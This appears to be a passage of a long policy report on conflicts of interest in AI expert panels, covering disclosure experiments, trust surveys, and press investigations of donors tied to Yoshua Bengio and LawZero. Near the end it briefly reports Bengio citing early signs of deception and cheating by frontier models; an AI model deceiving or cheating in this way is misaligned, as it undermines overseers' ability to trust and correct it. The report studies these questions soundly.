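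*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study of whether technology money is associated with the content of research. It examined 295 papers in leading journals and found that 49% had an author with recent ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, although readers could have learned of a tie from only 20% of the papers. Papers with ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work. A company would probably prefer research on its users' mistakes to research on its product. But the study compared topics rather than findings, and it could not establish whether ties had changed scientists' interests or companies had backed scientists who already had those interests.

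Their work also shows that declarations of competing interests can badly mislead a statistician. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared none, 42% had ties that the journals' rules covered. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports a similar case in which five of an AI policy article's 17 authors, including a vice-president at Meta, had undisclosed ties to companies. If a researcher counts such authors as independent, the two groups being compared become more alike, which may hide a real difference between them.

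### Employers, donors and views of AI risk

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, came closer to testing conclusions by asking AI experts how far they agreed with statements about risk. The averages run from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
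| Technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

In Field's survey, people in industry were slightly less worried about catastrophe than academics, but they were the least likely to call safety work a waste of time. The largest gaps were between safety researchers and everyone else. Only 111 of the 1,090 people contacted replied, and the reported averages are consistent with groups of 14 industry employees and seven safety researchers. The gap between academics and industry could easily be due to chance, and most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship programme.

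Selection is an obvious explanation for the safety researchers' answers, since people who think AI could cause a catastrophe are more likely to go into AI safety. Charities that share this concern fund some of the field, so their grants are probably correlated with alarming conclusions whether or not the money changes anyone's mind. The argument used against industry-funded optimists therefore applies to the safety researchers these charities fund.

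Donors could also affect which questions researchers ask. AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers, has received money from backers of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has paid for campaigns on AI's existential risks. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that some researchers thought the funding had influenced how the group framed its questions. AI Impacts could test this by giving half of its respondents questions written by a sceptic.

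Question wording may well affect survey results. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, reports a survey that asked more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI, without suggesting any answers. It concluded that existential threats were not what concerned them. The two results are compatible, because someone can think a risk deserves attention and still worry more about something else. But a panel that cited only one would give ministers a very different picture of expert opinion depending on which it chose.

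### A study nobody has done

No published study appears to have tested whether members' ties predict what an AI panel concludes. The UN Panel is too small to settle the question alone. Suppose eight of the ten members with company ties thought the evidence on a certain risk was weak, and 15 of the other 30 agreed. With so few people, that gap of 80% to 50% could be due to chance.

The roughly 2,600 people who applied for the UN Panel would make a much better sample. A university could send each of them the same 30 studies on, say, whether developers' safeguards work, and ask them to rate the same ten draft findings. The university would have to withhold the answers from the UN, or applicants might write what they thought would get them a seat next time. If all of them replied and 600 had company ties, a gap of about five percentage points between those with ties and those without would be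 distinguishable from chance. With a response rate like Field's, the gap would have to be about 14 points.

Researchers testing whether money goes with conclusions would need to look for financial ties in company announcements, grant databases and CVs instead of relying on declarations. They should count foundation money separately from company money, and record whether each finding would help or hurt the funder of the person who made it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts that ranks AI risks, lists contributors' affiliations. A smaller trial could start with that study if its team shared the individual ratings.

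To link people's views to a panel's report, coders who didn't know the members' ties could label each of its conclusions as pessimistic, neutral or optimistic. They should label each topic separately, because a conclusion can be mixed. *Why They Disagree* (2025) used AI models to label speakers' conclusions about AI in this way, and 174 of the 1,047 conclusions that covered several topics were mixed, for example optimistic about extinction but pessimistic about reliability. The coders could then check whether the report was closer to the views of members with ties than to those of the panel as a whole.

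Repeating the survey every year would help most with the selection problem, because some applicants would gain or lose a funder between surveys. If people became less critical of developers' safeguards only after receiving a company grant, while applicants without new grants did not, that would be good evidence that the money had changed their judgement. If they were already less critical before the grant, the company probably chose them for that reason.

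## Experiments and surveys: what disclosure does to advice and trust

If company money can change an expert's judgement, disclosure is the usual way to protect people who read that expert's report. *The Limits of Transparency*, by Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, noted that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure, and the UN Panel's rules do too. In theory, readers who know about an expert's tie to a company will discount the advice and end up closer to the truth. Researchers have tested this by giving some people a financial reason to mislead others.

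### The jar of coins

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore divided 147 students into advisers and estimators and asked them to guess how much money was in each of six jars of coins. Advisers could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators read an adviser's suggested value, then saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away.

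Estimators earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the true value, and less as the error grew. One group of advisers earned money on the same terms, so they shared the estimators' interest in accuracy. The other advisers earned more when the estimator guessed too high, up to $5.50 for a guess more than $5 above the true value. In half of these cases, the estimator didn't know about the conflict. In the other half, the estimator could read in large bold type under the suggestion that the adviser gained from high guesses. Every adviser also wrote down a private estimate and could earn a bonus for accuracy, so the researchers could see what advisers really thought.

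| Average | Shared interest | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Gap between suggestion and guess | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

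Advisers exaggerated more than twice as much when the estimator knew about the adviser's conflict of interest. Estimators moved further from the advice, but not enough to offset the added exaggeration. Disclosure raised the average suggestion by $4 but widened the gap between suggestion and guess by less than $2.50, and the estimators' errors grew by about 30%.

The average guess after disclosure was very close to the jars' average value of $18.16. This was partly luck, because the students tended to underestimate the coins and the inflated advice pulled their guesses up towards the truth. Individual guesses were nevertheless further off, because some were much too high and others much too low. The estimators apparently knew they should discount the advice but not by how much.

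The increases in exaggeration and error were statistically clear, while the fall in estimators' earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.052).

### Why the warning backfired

Cain and his colleagues proposed that disclosure gives advisers a moral licence, because they may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. Advisers may also exaggerate strategically because they expect people to discount their advice. The coin experiment couldn't separate these two motives. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) examined both in later studies and again concluded that disclosure can hurt the people it is supposed to protect.

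Listeners could limit the harm from either motive by discounting the advice enough, but people find it hard to ignore a number they have seen. Cain's dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, which has the same title as the 2005 article, describes a quiz in which 112 students answered questions such as how many people live in the United States (then 281 million). Before answering, students saw a suggestion of either 422 million or 141 million. Some also read a warning that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high or too low. Across the quiz, students' answers followed the suggestions, and the warnings made no significant difference.

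Cain also repeated the main experiment with 261 people and the prices of four houses near the campus. Estimators had detailed information about each house and kept the same adviser for all four rounds, so they had a chance to learn whether to distrust that adviser. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers who shared the estimators' interest suggested about $204,000, those with a hidden conflict $236,000, and those who had to write out their conflict by hand $255,000. This time estimators who were told of the conflict discounted the advice significantly, but disclosure affected earnings much as it had in the main experiment.

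### When disclosure helps

In all these experiments, advisers could not get rid of their conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) tested whether that mattered. Their advisers knew exactly how many dots in a large grid were filled, while their partners saw only a small corner of the grid. The partner earned $5 for a guess within ten dots of the truth, but the adviser earned up to $10 if the guess was much too high.

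When advisers had no choice about the conflict, disclosure backfired again. They overstated the number of dots by 92 on average when they had to disclose the conflict, compared with 29 when they didn't. With disclosure, their partners said they trusted the advice less but still made worse guesses.

In a second experiment, advisers could refuse the conflict of interest and earn money only if their partner was accurate. When their choice would stay secret, 63% accepted the conflict, compared with 33% when they had to disclose it. Disclosure cut the average overstatement from 62 dots to 8 and raised the share of partners who guessed correctly from 14% to 35%. A third experiment let some advisers choose whether to disclose, and told their partners if they chose not to. Of these advisers, 23% accepted the conflict, compared with 16% under compulsory disclosure and 39% when nobody disclosed.

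Disclosure therefore helped by persuading people to give up their conflicts. It did little to make the remaining conflicts safe, since advisers who took the conflict and disclosed it still overstated the number of dots by 52 on average. This suggests publishing science panel candidates' ties before appointment, while they can still sell shares or end a consultancy. Publishing ties would help less with a member whose main job is at an AI company, because few people would give up a career for an unpaid seat.

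Competition among advisers might be another protection. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a later coin-jar experiment with advisers who had reputations to protect. They argued that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Governments have little choice of advisers in AI, where the same man leads one international panel and co-chairs the other.

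In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) were sceptical of the more encouraging experiments, arguing that disclosure works best in laboratories that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Sah and Loewenstein's advisers knew the right number, so any large overstatement was a lie. But nobody knows the right answer to most of the questions an AI panel considers, so a member with a tie to a company can give a biased answer in good faith.

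### How readers react to a funder's name

In *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) gave 269 doctors summaries of trials of three invented drugs. They randomly varied the quality of each trial's methods and the statement about its funding. The doctors recognised better methods, but they had less confidence in company-funded trials even when the quality was the same. They had the most confidence in trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health, according to NEJM Clinician.

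The Petrie-Flom Center (2012) reported that the result worried the researchers because they thought a trial's rigour should matter more than its funder. But the doctors had reason to be suspicious, since company-sponsored trials favour the sponsor more often even when their methods are sound. The experiment can't show whether the doctors discounted these trials by the right amount. NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) pointed out that the doctors also knew the trials were invented and the study was about funding, which may have made them more suspicious than they would be at work.

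Disclosure had little effect on other doctors. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, an experiment with general practitioners, found no evidence that disclosing either one greatly changed their confidence in a trial's conclusions. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Dutch psychiatrists judged a trial of a fictitious drug about the same whether or not they knew that a company had paid for it. Psychiatrists who received company money or visits from sales representatives found the trial more credible. If officials are similar, those who deal most with AI companies may discount company-linked findings the least.

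Members of the public seem to react more strongly. In *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships*, Besley, McCright and colleagues (2017) told 526 Americans about a planned study of trans fats in food. They randomly varied the study's partners across every combination of the food company Kellogg's, Purdue University, a government health agency and the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how fair they expected the research to be.

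Including Kellogg's lowered the rating by 0.92 points. All eight partnerships with Kellogg's scored below all seven without it. The advocacy group raised the rating by 0.41 points, while the university and the government agency made no clear difference. A second experiment on genetically modified grain, with 627 people, had similar results. No research had taken place in either case, so participants were judging only the list of names.

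Safeguards restored little of this trust. *Conflict of Interest Mitigation Procedures May Have Little Influence* describes two later experiments with more than 2,300 people in total. Some participants read that the researchers would work independently of their funders, answer to an independent advisory board, or publish all their data. In the second experiment, a partnership between Purdue and Kellogg's scored 4.45 with no safeguard and at most 5.20 with one or more. Purdue and the advocacy group scored at least 5.51 with or without safeguards. Two or three safeguards did no better than one.

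These participants read a few sentences about an imaginary project. A journalist or diplomat who had followed a real panel for years might take its safeguards more seriously.

### Trust in climate scientists and in voices on AI

The 2009 release of climate researchers' emails was a real-world test of trust in their field. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, analysed surveys in which American adults rated scientists on a five-point scale. Climate scientists scored 3.62 for trustworthiness in 2023, about the same as scientists in general a year later (3.60). But liberals and conservatives differed more in their overall view of climate scientists (by 1.32 points) than of scientists in general (0.85).

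Average trust was therefore no lower for climate scientists 14 years after the emails, though it was more divided along political lines. The surveys have no figures from before 2009, so they can't show whether the emails caused any of that division, or whether trust fell and then recovered.

Americans rated AI scientists only 2.97 for trustworthiness in 2025. They also rated AI scientists lower than climate scientists for being unbiased in their field (2.79 against 3.31). The political gap was small, at 0.28 points. An AI panel therefore starts with less trust among Americans than a climate panel would, but is more likely to be believed by both parties.

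*Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026), a report for the communications firm CARMA, surveyed 6,300 people in 19 countries and found that academics were the most trusted voices on AI and chief executives were among the least trusted. A survey by the Collective Intelligence Project similarly found that people trusted public research institutions more than companies or elected representatives (reported in CleanTechnica's *Study suggests people trust AI more that government and social media*, 2026). But people also trusted chatbots more than elected representatives, so high trust is not good evidence that a source is independent.

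Trust in governments on AI varies widely between countries. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), an American survey, gave the federal government the worst score for using AI responsibly. The share of people who trusted it was 28 points smaller than the share who didn't, compared with 14 points for AI companies and 3 for schools and universities. In India, 89% of people trusted their government to regulate AI effectively, according to a Pew survey cited by Sanchis. These questions were about using and regulating AI, not describing it truthfully, but the answers suggest that giving a government official a seat on a panel could damage its reputation in the United States and improve it in India.

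People who distrust companies may still support their paying for research, even if they doubt the results. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, found that 52% of Americans supported industry funding for AI research and 47% supported federal funding.

### Forty experts and one text

None of these studies reproduces the conditions of the UN Panel, where 40 experts with different ties write one text. Even a reader with a full list of those ties would struggle to know how much to discount the text.

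Suppose 30 panel members without company ties think there is a 40% chance that a certain safeguard will fail within a year, and ten members with ties say 20%. If the panel averaged their views, it would report 35%. If one of the ten drafted the sentence and nobody objected, it would report 20%. To get back to the 40% estimate, a reader would need to add five points in the first case and 20 in the second, but the list of ties would be the same in both.

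Other panel members are better placed than the reader to correct a colleague's bias. They know the field, can check the evidence and have months to argue, whereas the estimators had only ten seconds to look at a jar. But a declaration can make it awkward to object. Sah and Loewenstein cited earlier research in which disclosure reduced people's trust in advice but increased the pressure to follow it. If a panel member declares his job at Meta and a colleague challenges him straight afterwards, the colleague may seem to be calling him dishonest.

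People with a conflict of interest may not know that they are biased. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, found that affiliation with an interested party influenced people's private judgements even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Participants seemed to believe their own biased assessments. The UN Panel members' promise to take no instructions does not protect against this kind of bias.

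If panel members declare their interests confidentially to an office, they might feel that they had done their duty by filling in a form, while readers would get no warning of those interests. This is a guess, because no experiment here tested confidential declarations. Such declarations can still be useful if they lead to recusals.

Public trust can be higher or lower than actual independence warrants. In the dot experiment, people rated advisers with hidden conflicts as more honest than those who disclosed theirs. A panel of only professors would probably also get high ratings, although many of them might have company grants. But people marked down the study with Kellogg's before anyone had collected data, so their ratings could not have depended on how well the researchers did the work.

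The UN Panel could probably raise public trust by replacing its four members from large US companies, even with people who had grants from the same companies. Publishing its drafts and comments would better show whether anyone had slanted the text, but the trans-fat experiments suggest that few people would trust the panel much more as a result.

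## Press investigations: catastrophic-risk advocacy and its funders

In the disclosure experiments, researchers told participants which people had a stake in the advice, but readers of the UN Panel's reports mostly learn about members' ties from journalists, because the UN publishes only short biographies. Since 2023, reporters and commentators have written several times about the ties between people who warn that AI could cause a catastrophe and the donors who share that fear.

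The strongest version of the charge starts with Yoshua Bengio, who chaired both editions of the Safety Report, co-chairs the UN Panel, and has warned of catastrophe since 2023. Wealthy people who agree with him fund LawZero, the non-profit he founded, and some of them also put money into Anthropic or OpenAI. According to the charge, the reports then give catastrophic risks more room than the evidence justifies, and governments that believe the reports fund more safety research or pass rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't. This doesn't require anyone to lie, only that donors give money and prominence to sincere people on one side of a scientific dispute.

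### Earlier versions of the charge

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which placed them. Open Philanthropy is a foundation that spends mainly the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Critics feared that the fellows would steer lawmakers towards remote dangers and towards licensing rules that suited the leading companies. Horizon replied that it did not promote a policy agenda. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky also had personal ties to AI companies, as he had sat on OpenAI's board and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

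Politico showed who funded whom, but the effect on policy was harder to see, since Congress passed no licensing law in the following two years. Open Philanthropy has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Its *Conflict of Interest Policy* acknowledges that many of its staff "are actively involved in, or have close personal ties to" organisations that benefit from its grants. It regards these ties as a source of both useful information and conflicts.

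American officials later made the charge against companies. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance said that when a large incumbent asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. That October David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks is a venture capitalist whose firm invests in technology start-ups, so he had his own interest in lighter rules.

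Two critics of effective altruism, the movement closest to these donors, revived the argument. Torres predicted in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026) that Anthropic's stock market listing would bring the movement billions of dollars. Williams argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (2026) that the movement had grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI.

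Sacks and Williams both object to the close ties between safety advocates and AI companies. Sacks argues that the warnings were exaggerated to produce more regulation, while Williams argues that the ties left the movement unable to stop the industry. A reader who accepted both arguments would not know whether an AI panel's warnings were too strong or too weak.

### The Byline Times investigation

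Nafeez Ahmed's article for Byline Times appeared on 25 September 2026, four days after the UN Panel published its brief on the OpenAI incident. In the summary, Ahmed called the panel "supposedly independent" and reported "close ties to donors who financed the AI giants they have assessed". According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

In using the quoted word, an official might have meant only that members had declared some conflicts and that the UN was managing them. Candidates had to disclose their conflicts, so states expected some to have them, and this reading would fit the later account of recusals by Kahl. The official could also have been admitting that the safeguards had failed or that a conflict had affected a report, but neither the headline nor the summary supports that reading.

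### Who pays for LawZero

LawZero's donors fit Ahmed's description of people who financed AI companies. The non-profit started in June 2025 with $30 million. *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero, a nonprofit AI safety lab* (Zeff, 2025) lists Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute among the donors. LawZero announced that a later grant from the Gates Foundation brought the total to more than $35 million. It discloses its donors on its website.

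| Donor | Known link to an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | Invested early in DeepMind; led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021 |
| Eric Schmidt | Ran Google; invested in the same Anthropic round |
| Open Philanthropy | Granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017; Moskovitz invested in the same Anthropic round |
| Future of Life Institute | Tallinn is a co-founder |
| Gates Foundation | Bill Gates co-founded Microsoft, a large investor in OpenAI |

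Anthropic named Tallinn, Schmidt and Moskovitz as investors when it announced the funding round. The other links are weaker. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI came with a board seat but no shares, because OpenAI was then purely a non-profit. Tallinn's DeepMind investment ended when Google bought the company in 2014.

Current ownership is harder to establish. A company that lists its shares in the United States must name any shareholder with more than 5%, but smaller holdings can stay private. Someone who invested in 2021 might have since sold everything or still own shares worth many times what they paid.

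Fortune (2020) reported that Tallinn also co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and gave money to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, also funded the Oxford institute. A few rich technologists have therefore paid for much of the research on catastrophic risk, and some of them also financed the companies whose products might cause it.

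Even if a donor owns many shares in an AI company, we can't infer which conclusions they want in a report. Suppose a LawZero donor owns $200 million of Anthropic shares. The shares may rise if governments respond to a UN report by requiring expensive safety tests, because small competitors may give up. They may lose half their value if governments instead stop companies from training larger models. The Future of Life Institute campaigned for a pause in 2023 and for a ban on superintelligence in 2025. Either would probably have cost Anthropic's shareholders a lot of money, so the campaigns seem unlikely to have been a way to protect Tallinn's investment.

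To affect a UN Panel report, a donor would also have to influence LawZero, which would have to influence Bengio, who would then have to persuade the panel's 39 other members. None of the LawZero donors named above is among the four donors that the panel's secretariat thanked. Bengio has more control over the Safety Report, where he decides the wording, but the British government paid that report's writers through Mila.

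### The British grant and Bengio's several posts

Bengio's overlapping posts are better documented than his donors' holdings. When the UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, its research-funding programme, in July 2025, Bengio joined the expert advisory board. By February 2026 the institute had chosen 60 projects, including one that he leads at LawZero. The grant covers staff costs and overheads and is worth up to £697,756 over 21 months. Kahl pointed out that the money goes to LawZero, not to Bengio personally.

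The project concerns "Scientist AI", a system that LawZero wants to build as a safer alternative to autonomous agents. One component would propose hypotheses and another would check them, in ordinary language that people can follow. Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Launches Research Group to Help Build Safer Agents* (2025) describes the system as a guardrail for agents.

According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the open competition drew more than 800 applications, staff shortlisted 101, and expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. About one application in 13 succeeded. A project led by one of the world's most cited computer scientists might well have succeeded without favouritism.

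In October 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked about the advisory board's part in funding decisions, its members' declarations and recusals in the first round, and the size of LawZero's award. The government gave the amount and said that the board "has no role in individual grant selection or funding decisions". It did not answer the question about declarations and recusals, so the public has no way to know whether suitable arrangements were in place.

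The answer also left out the stage before selection. Advisers were supposed to guide the programme's direction and research focus, and an adviser can help his own organisation by suggesting a priority that suits it, without seeing any applications. The institute published the first call for proposals on the day it announced the board. Bengio could have influenced that call only if officials consulted him beforehand, and they haven't said whether they did.

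Bengio also chairs the group that advises the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which helps to fund the Alignment Project. Anthropic, OpenAI and Schmidt Sciences, one of Schmidt's philanthropies, support it too. LawZero thus receives money from a programme that two of the companies Bengio assesses help to fund. DIGIT, a Scottish technology news site, named Zico Kolter among the other advisers at the launch. Kolter had joined OpenAI's board in 2024, so if advisers could steer the programme towards their own interests, the concern would apply to him as well as to Bengio.

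British ministers published much more about a similar problem that September. Matt Clifford had accepted a job at Anthropic while chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research and supports the Alignment Project. Officials agreed on safeguards in August, but he resigned four days after the job became public and stayed on as chair until November while ministers looked for a successor. The science minister, McDonald (2026), set out the terms for this period in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee. Clifford had to withdraw from any decision that might disproportionately benefit Anthropic, ARIA could not agree to partnerships with the company, and the agency had to report every two weeks on how it was using the safeguards.

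Clifford's conflict of interest was sharper, because he was going to work for a company. But the letter shows that a government can publish recusal terms for a named person without revealing anything very private. Ministers could do the same for the four advisers, or explain why no recusals were necessary.

Kahl also raised the possibility that one appointment helps lead to the next. When Britain made Bengio chair of the Safety Report, it listed his membership of a UN advisory board among his credentials. Several governments and international bodies have since chosen him, but their choices would be weaker evidence of his impartiality if each had relied mainly on the previous selector's judgement.

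### How much room catastrophe gets

Readers can check the complaint about content against the contents page of the UN Panel's first report, where the starting pages show roughly how long each section is. The report's two main chapters, on the evidence and on findings by domain, have 15 sections over about 30 pages.

| Subjects of the sections | Pages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI capabilities, agents, and the management and reliability of systems | 9 | 30% |
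| Security and the environment | 3 | 10% |
| The few organisations that train frontier models | 2 | 7% |
| Unequal access, useful applications, jobs, rights, information, culture and children | 16 | 53% |

These numbers could be off by a few pages, because sections can begin partway down a page and their titles don't cover everything in them. Even if the first three rows were entirely about frontier AI, they would make up less than half of the two chapters. Catastrophe must take up a smaller share, since those rows also include the environment and ordinary advances in AI.

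The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI devoted three paragraphs of its executive summary to risks. The first covers harms that are already happening, such as sexual deepfakes, chatbots linked to deaths, and cyberattacks. The second covers possible catastrophes, and the third covers unequal risks and concentrated power. At least one critic read the report mainly as a warning about concentrated power. An article in Tech Policy Press agreed with the panel about countries' dependence on foreign models and cloud services, but objected that a proposed global AI fund would not do enough about it.

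Page counts do not show what the panel emphasized. The critics' best evidence is that the panel focused its central warning on safeguards and its first brief on loss of control. But the brief responded to a real incident at a leading company, and a panel that wanted to frighten governments could have gone much further. According to its press release, the brief "does not predict severe loss of control", though it also did not treat the uncertainty as a sign that systems will remain controllable.

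Tucker and colleagues linked the report's priorities to prominent members' research but wrote that they did not doubt those members' integrity. They asked for an account of how the panel ranked its topics, which would be a reasonable request even if no member received donor funding. How much of an AI assessment should cover future catastrophe is a separate question, and people without financial ties disagree about it.

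Salvaggio went further and saw Bengio's outlook in the report's definition of AI as systems that "perceive, learn and act". The definition is weak evidence of Bengio's influence. The OECD had already dropped the phrase "human-defined" from its own definition in 2023, and the UN Panel removed objectives altogether. Bengio would have had good reason to keep objectives in the definition, since his main worry is AI agents with objectives of their own. Salvaggio's objection to the human-sounding language is stronger, because a reader who thinks of an AI system as learning from experience may forget that a company chose how to train it.

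### Is a strongly held view a conflict of interest?

Bengio reached his view before LawZero had any donors. In March 2023, more than two years before LawZero started, he signed an open letter calling for a pause in the training of the most powerful models. He did have earlier money from one of these donors, Open Philanthropy, which gave Mila $2.4 million in 2017 for research on risks from advanced AI. That grant came about six years before he signed the letter.

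Bengio also gives reasons that other scientists can check. In an interview for Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, he said that several of his concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", and pointed to early signs of deception and cheating in frontier models. A considered view should develop in this way. The IPCC is right not to treat a strong opinion alone as a conflict of interest. Nobody would ask a cardiologist to leave a panel on heart disease because she had concluded that smoking causes heart attacks.

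One way to judge a conflict of interest is to ask what an expert would lose by changing their mind. A tenured professor who decided that advanced AI was safe might have to admit that he had been wrong, but he would keep his job. Bengio would also have to tell the donors and staff of LawZero, a $35 million institute, that it had lost much of its purpose. A research director at Meta who decided that companies should stop training frontier models would probably have to find another employer. By this test, Bengio's post at LawZero is a conflict of interest regardless of what shares its donors own, but his opinion is not.

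Bengio's conflict of interest is disclosed and fairly ordinary. It could be enough for him to stay out of passages on which safety research governments should fund or on systems like Scientist AI. There is no sign so far that he has used the UN Panel to promote LawZero's method. In the press release for the September brief, the panel took its examples of good practice, including incident reporting and independent scrutiny, from aviation, medicine and cybersecurity.

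The other 39 members are a further protection. The UN says members' backgrounds range from technical research to policy and ethics. The panel includes Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's lives online, and the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, neither of whom built a career on warnings of catastrophe. Members also elected Bengio as co-chair when his opinions were well known. But a mixed membership limits the problem without removing it, because a co-chair probably has more influence than one vote in 40 over what the panel discusses and how it presents its findings to the press.

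Companies often fund the other side. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund for candidates who oppose strict AI rules. It had more than $100 million, about three times what LawZero had raised. This spending also counts against Salvaggio's claim that warnings of catastrophe work as free advertising for the industry. If such warnings were simply good for business, the industry would have little reason to spend so much fighting the rules they encourage.

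Anthropic is a partial exception. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. The donation fits Sacks's accusation, although a company can sincerely support a rule that also benefits it.

### From ties to a tilt in the text

A good investigation of ties can establish whether a donor paid an institute, when and how much, and whether an expert declared it. With access to the declarations, a reporter could also find out whether the UN missed something. These findings would not show that a sentence in a report is wrong or too strong, which would require examining the text.

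Researchers could test a panel's report for bias by comparing its wording with its evidence. Suppose they picked 40 findings, ten on catastrophic risks and 30 on other subjects. One group of scientists would grade the evidence for each finding from 1 to 5 without seeing how the panel had described it. Another group would grade how confident the panel's wording was on the same scale. If the evidence averaged 2.5 in both sets, but the wording averaged 4 for catastrophic risks and 2.5 for everything else, the report would be overstating its findings on catastrophic risks. If the wording matched the evidence in both sets, the remaining complaint would be about the panel's choice of subjects.

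Researchers could also look for clues in the panel's citations. They could ask specialists with no ties to these donors or to AI companies to name the best studies on loss of control, then see whether the panel had passed over many of them in favour of work by institutes that Tallinn, Schmidt or Coefficient Giving support. Without that comparison, a high number of citations to these institutes would mean little, because they do a large share of the research in this field.

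Drafts and the comments on them would be better evidence than either, as they would be for pressure from governments.

Even a proven tilt could come from members' sincere beliefs, so linking it to donors would require a comparison over time. That comparison could start with the interim Safety Report of May 2024, which Bengio oversaw more than a year before LawZero's launch. Donor influence would be a plausible explanation if he described the same kind of evidence more alarmingly after the donations than before them, but not if his language had changed only where the evidence had.
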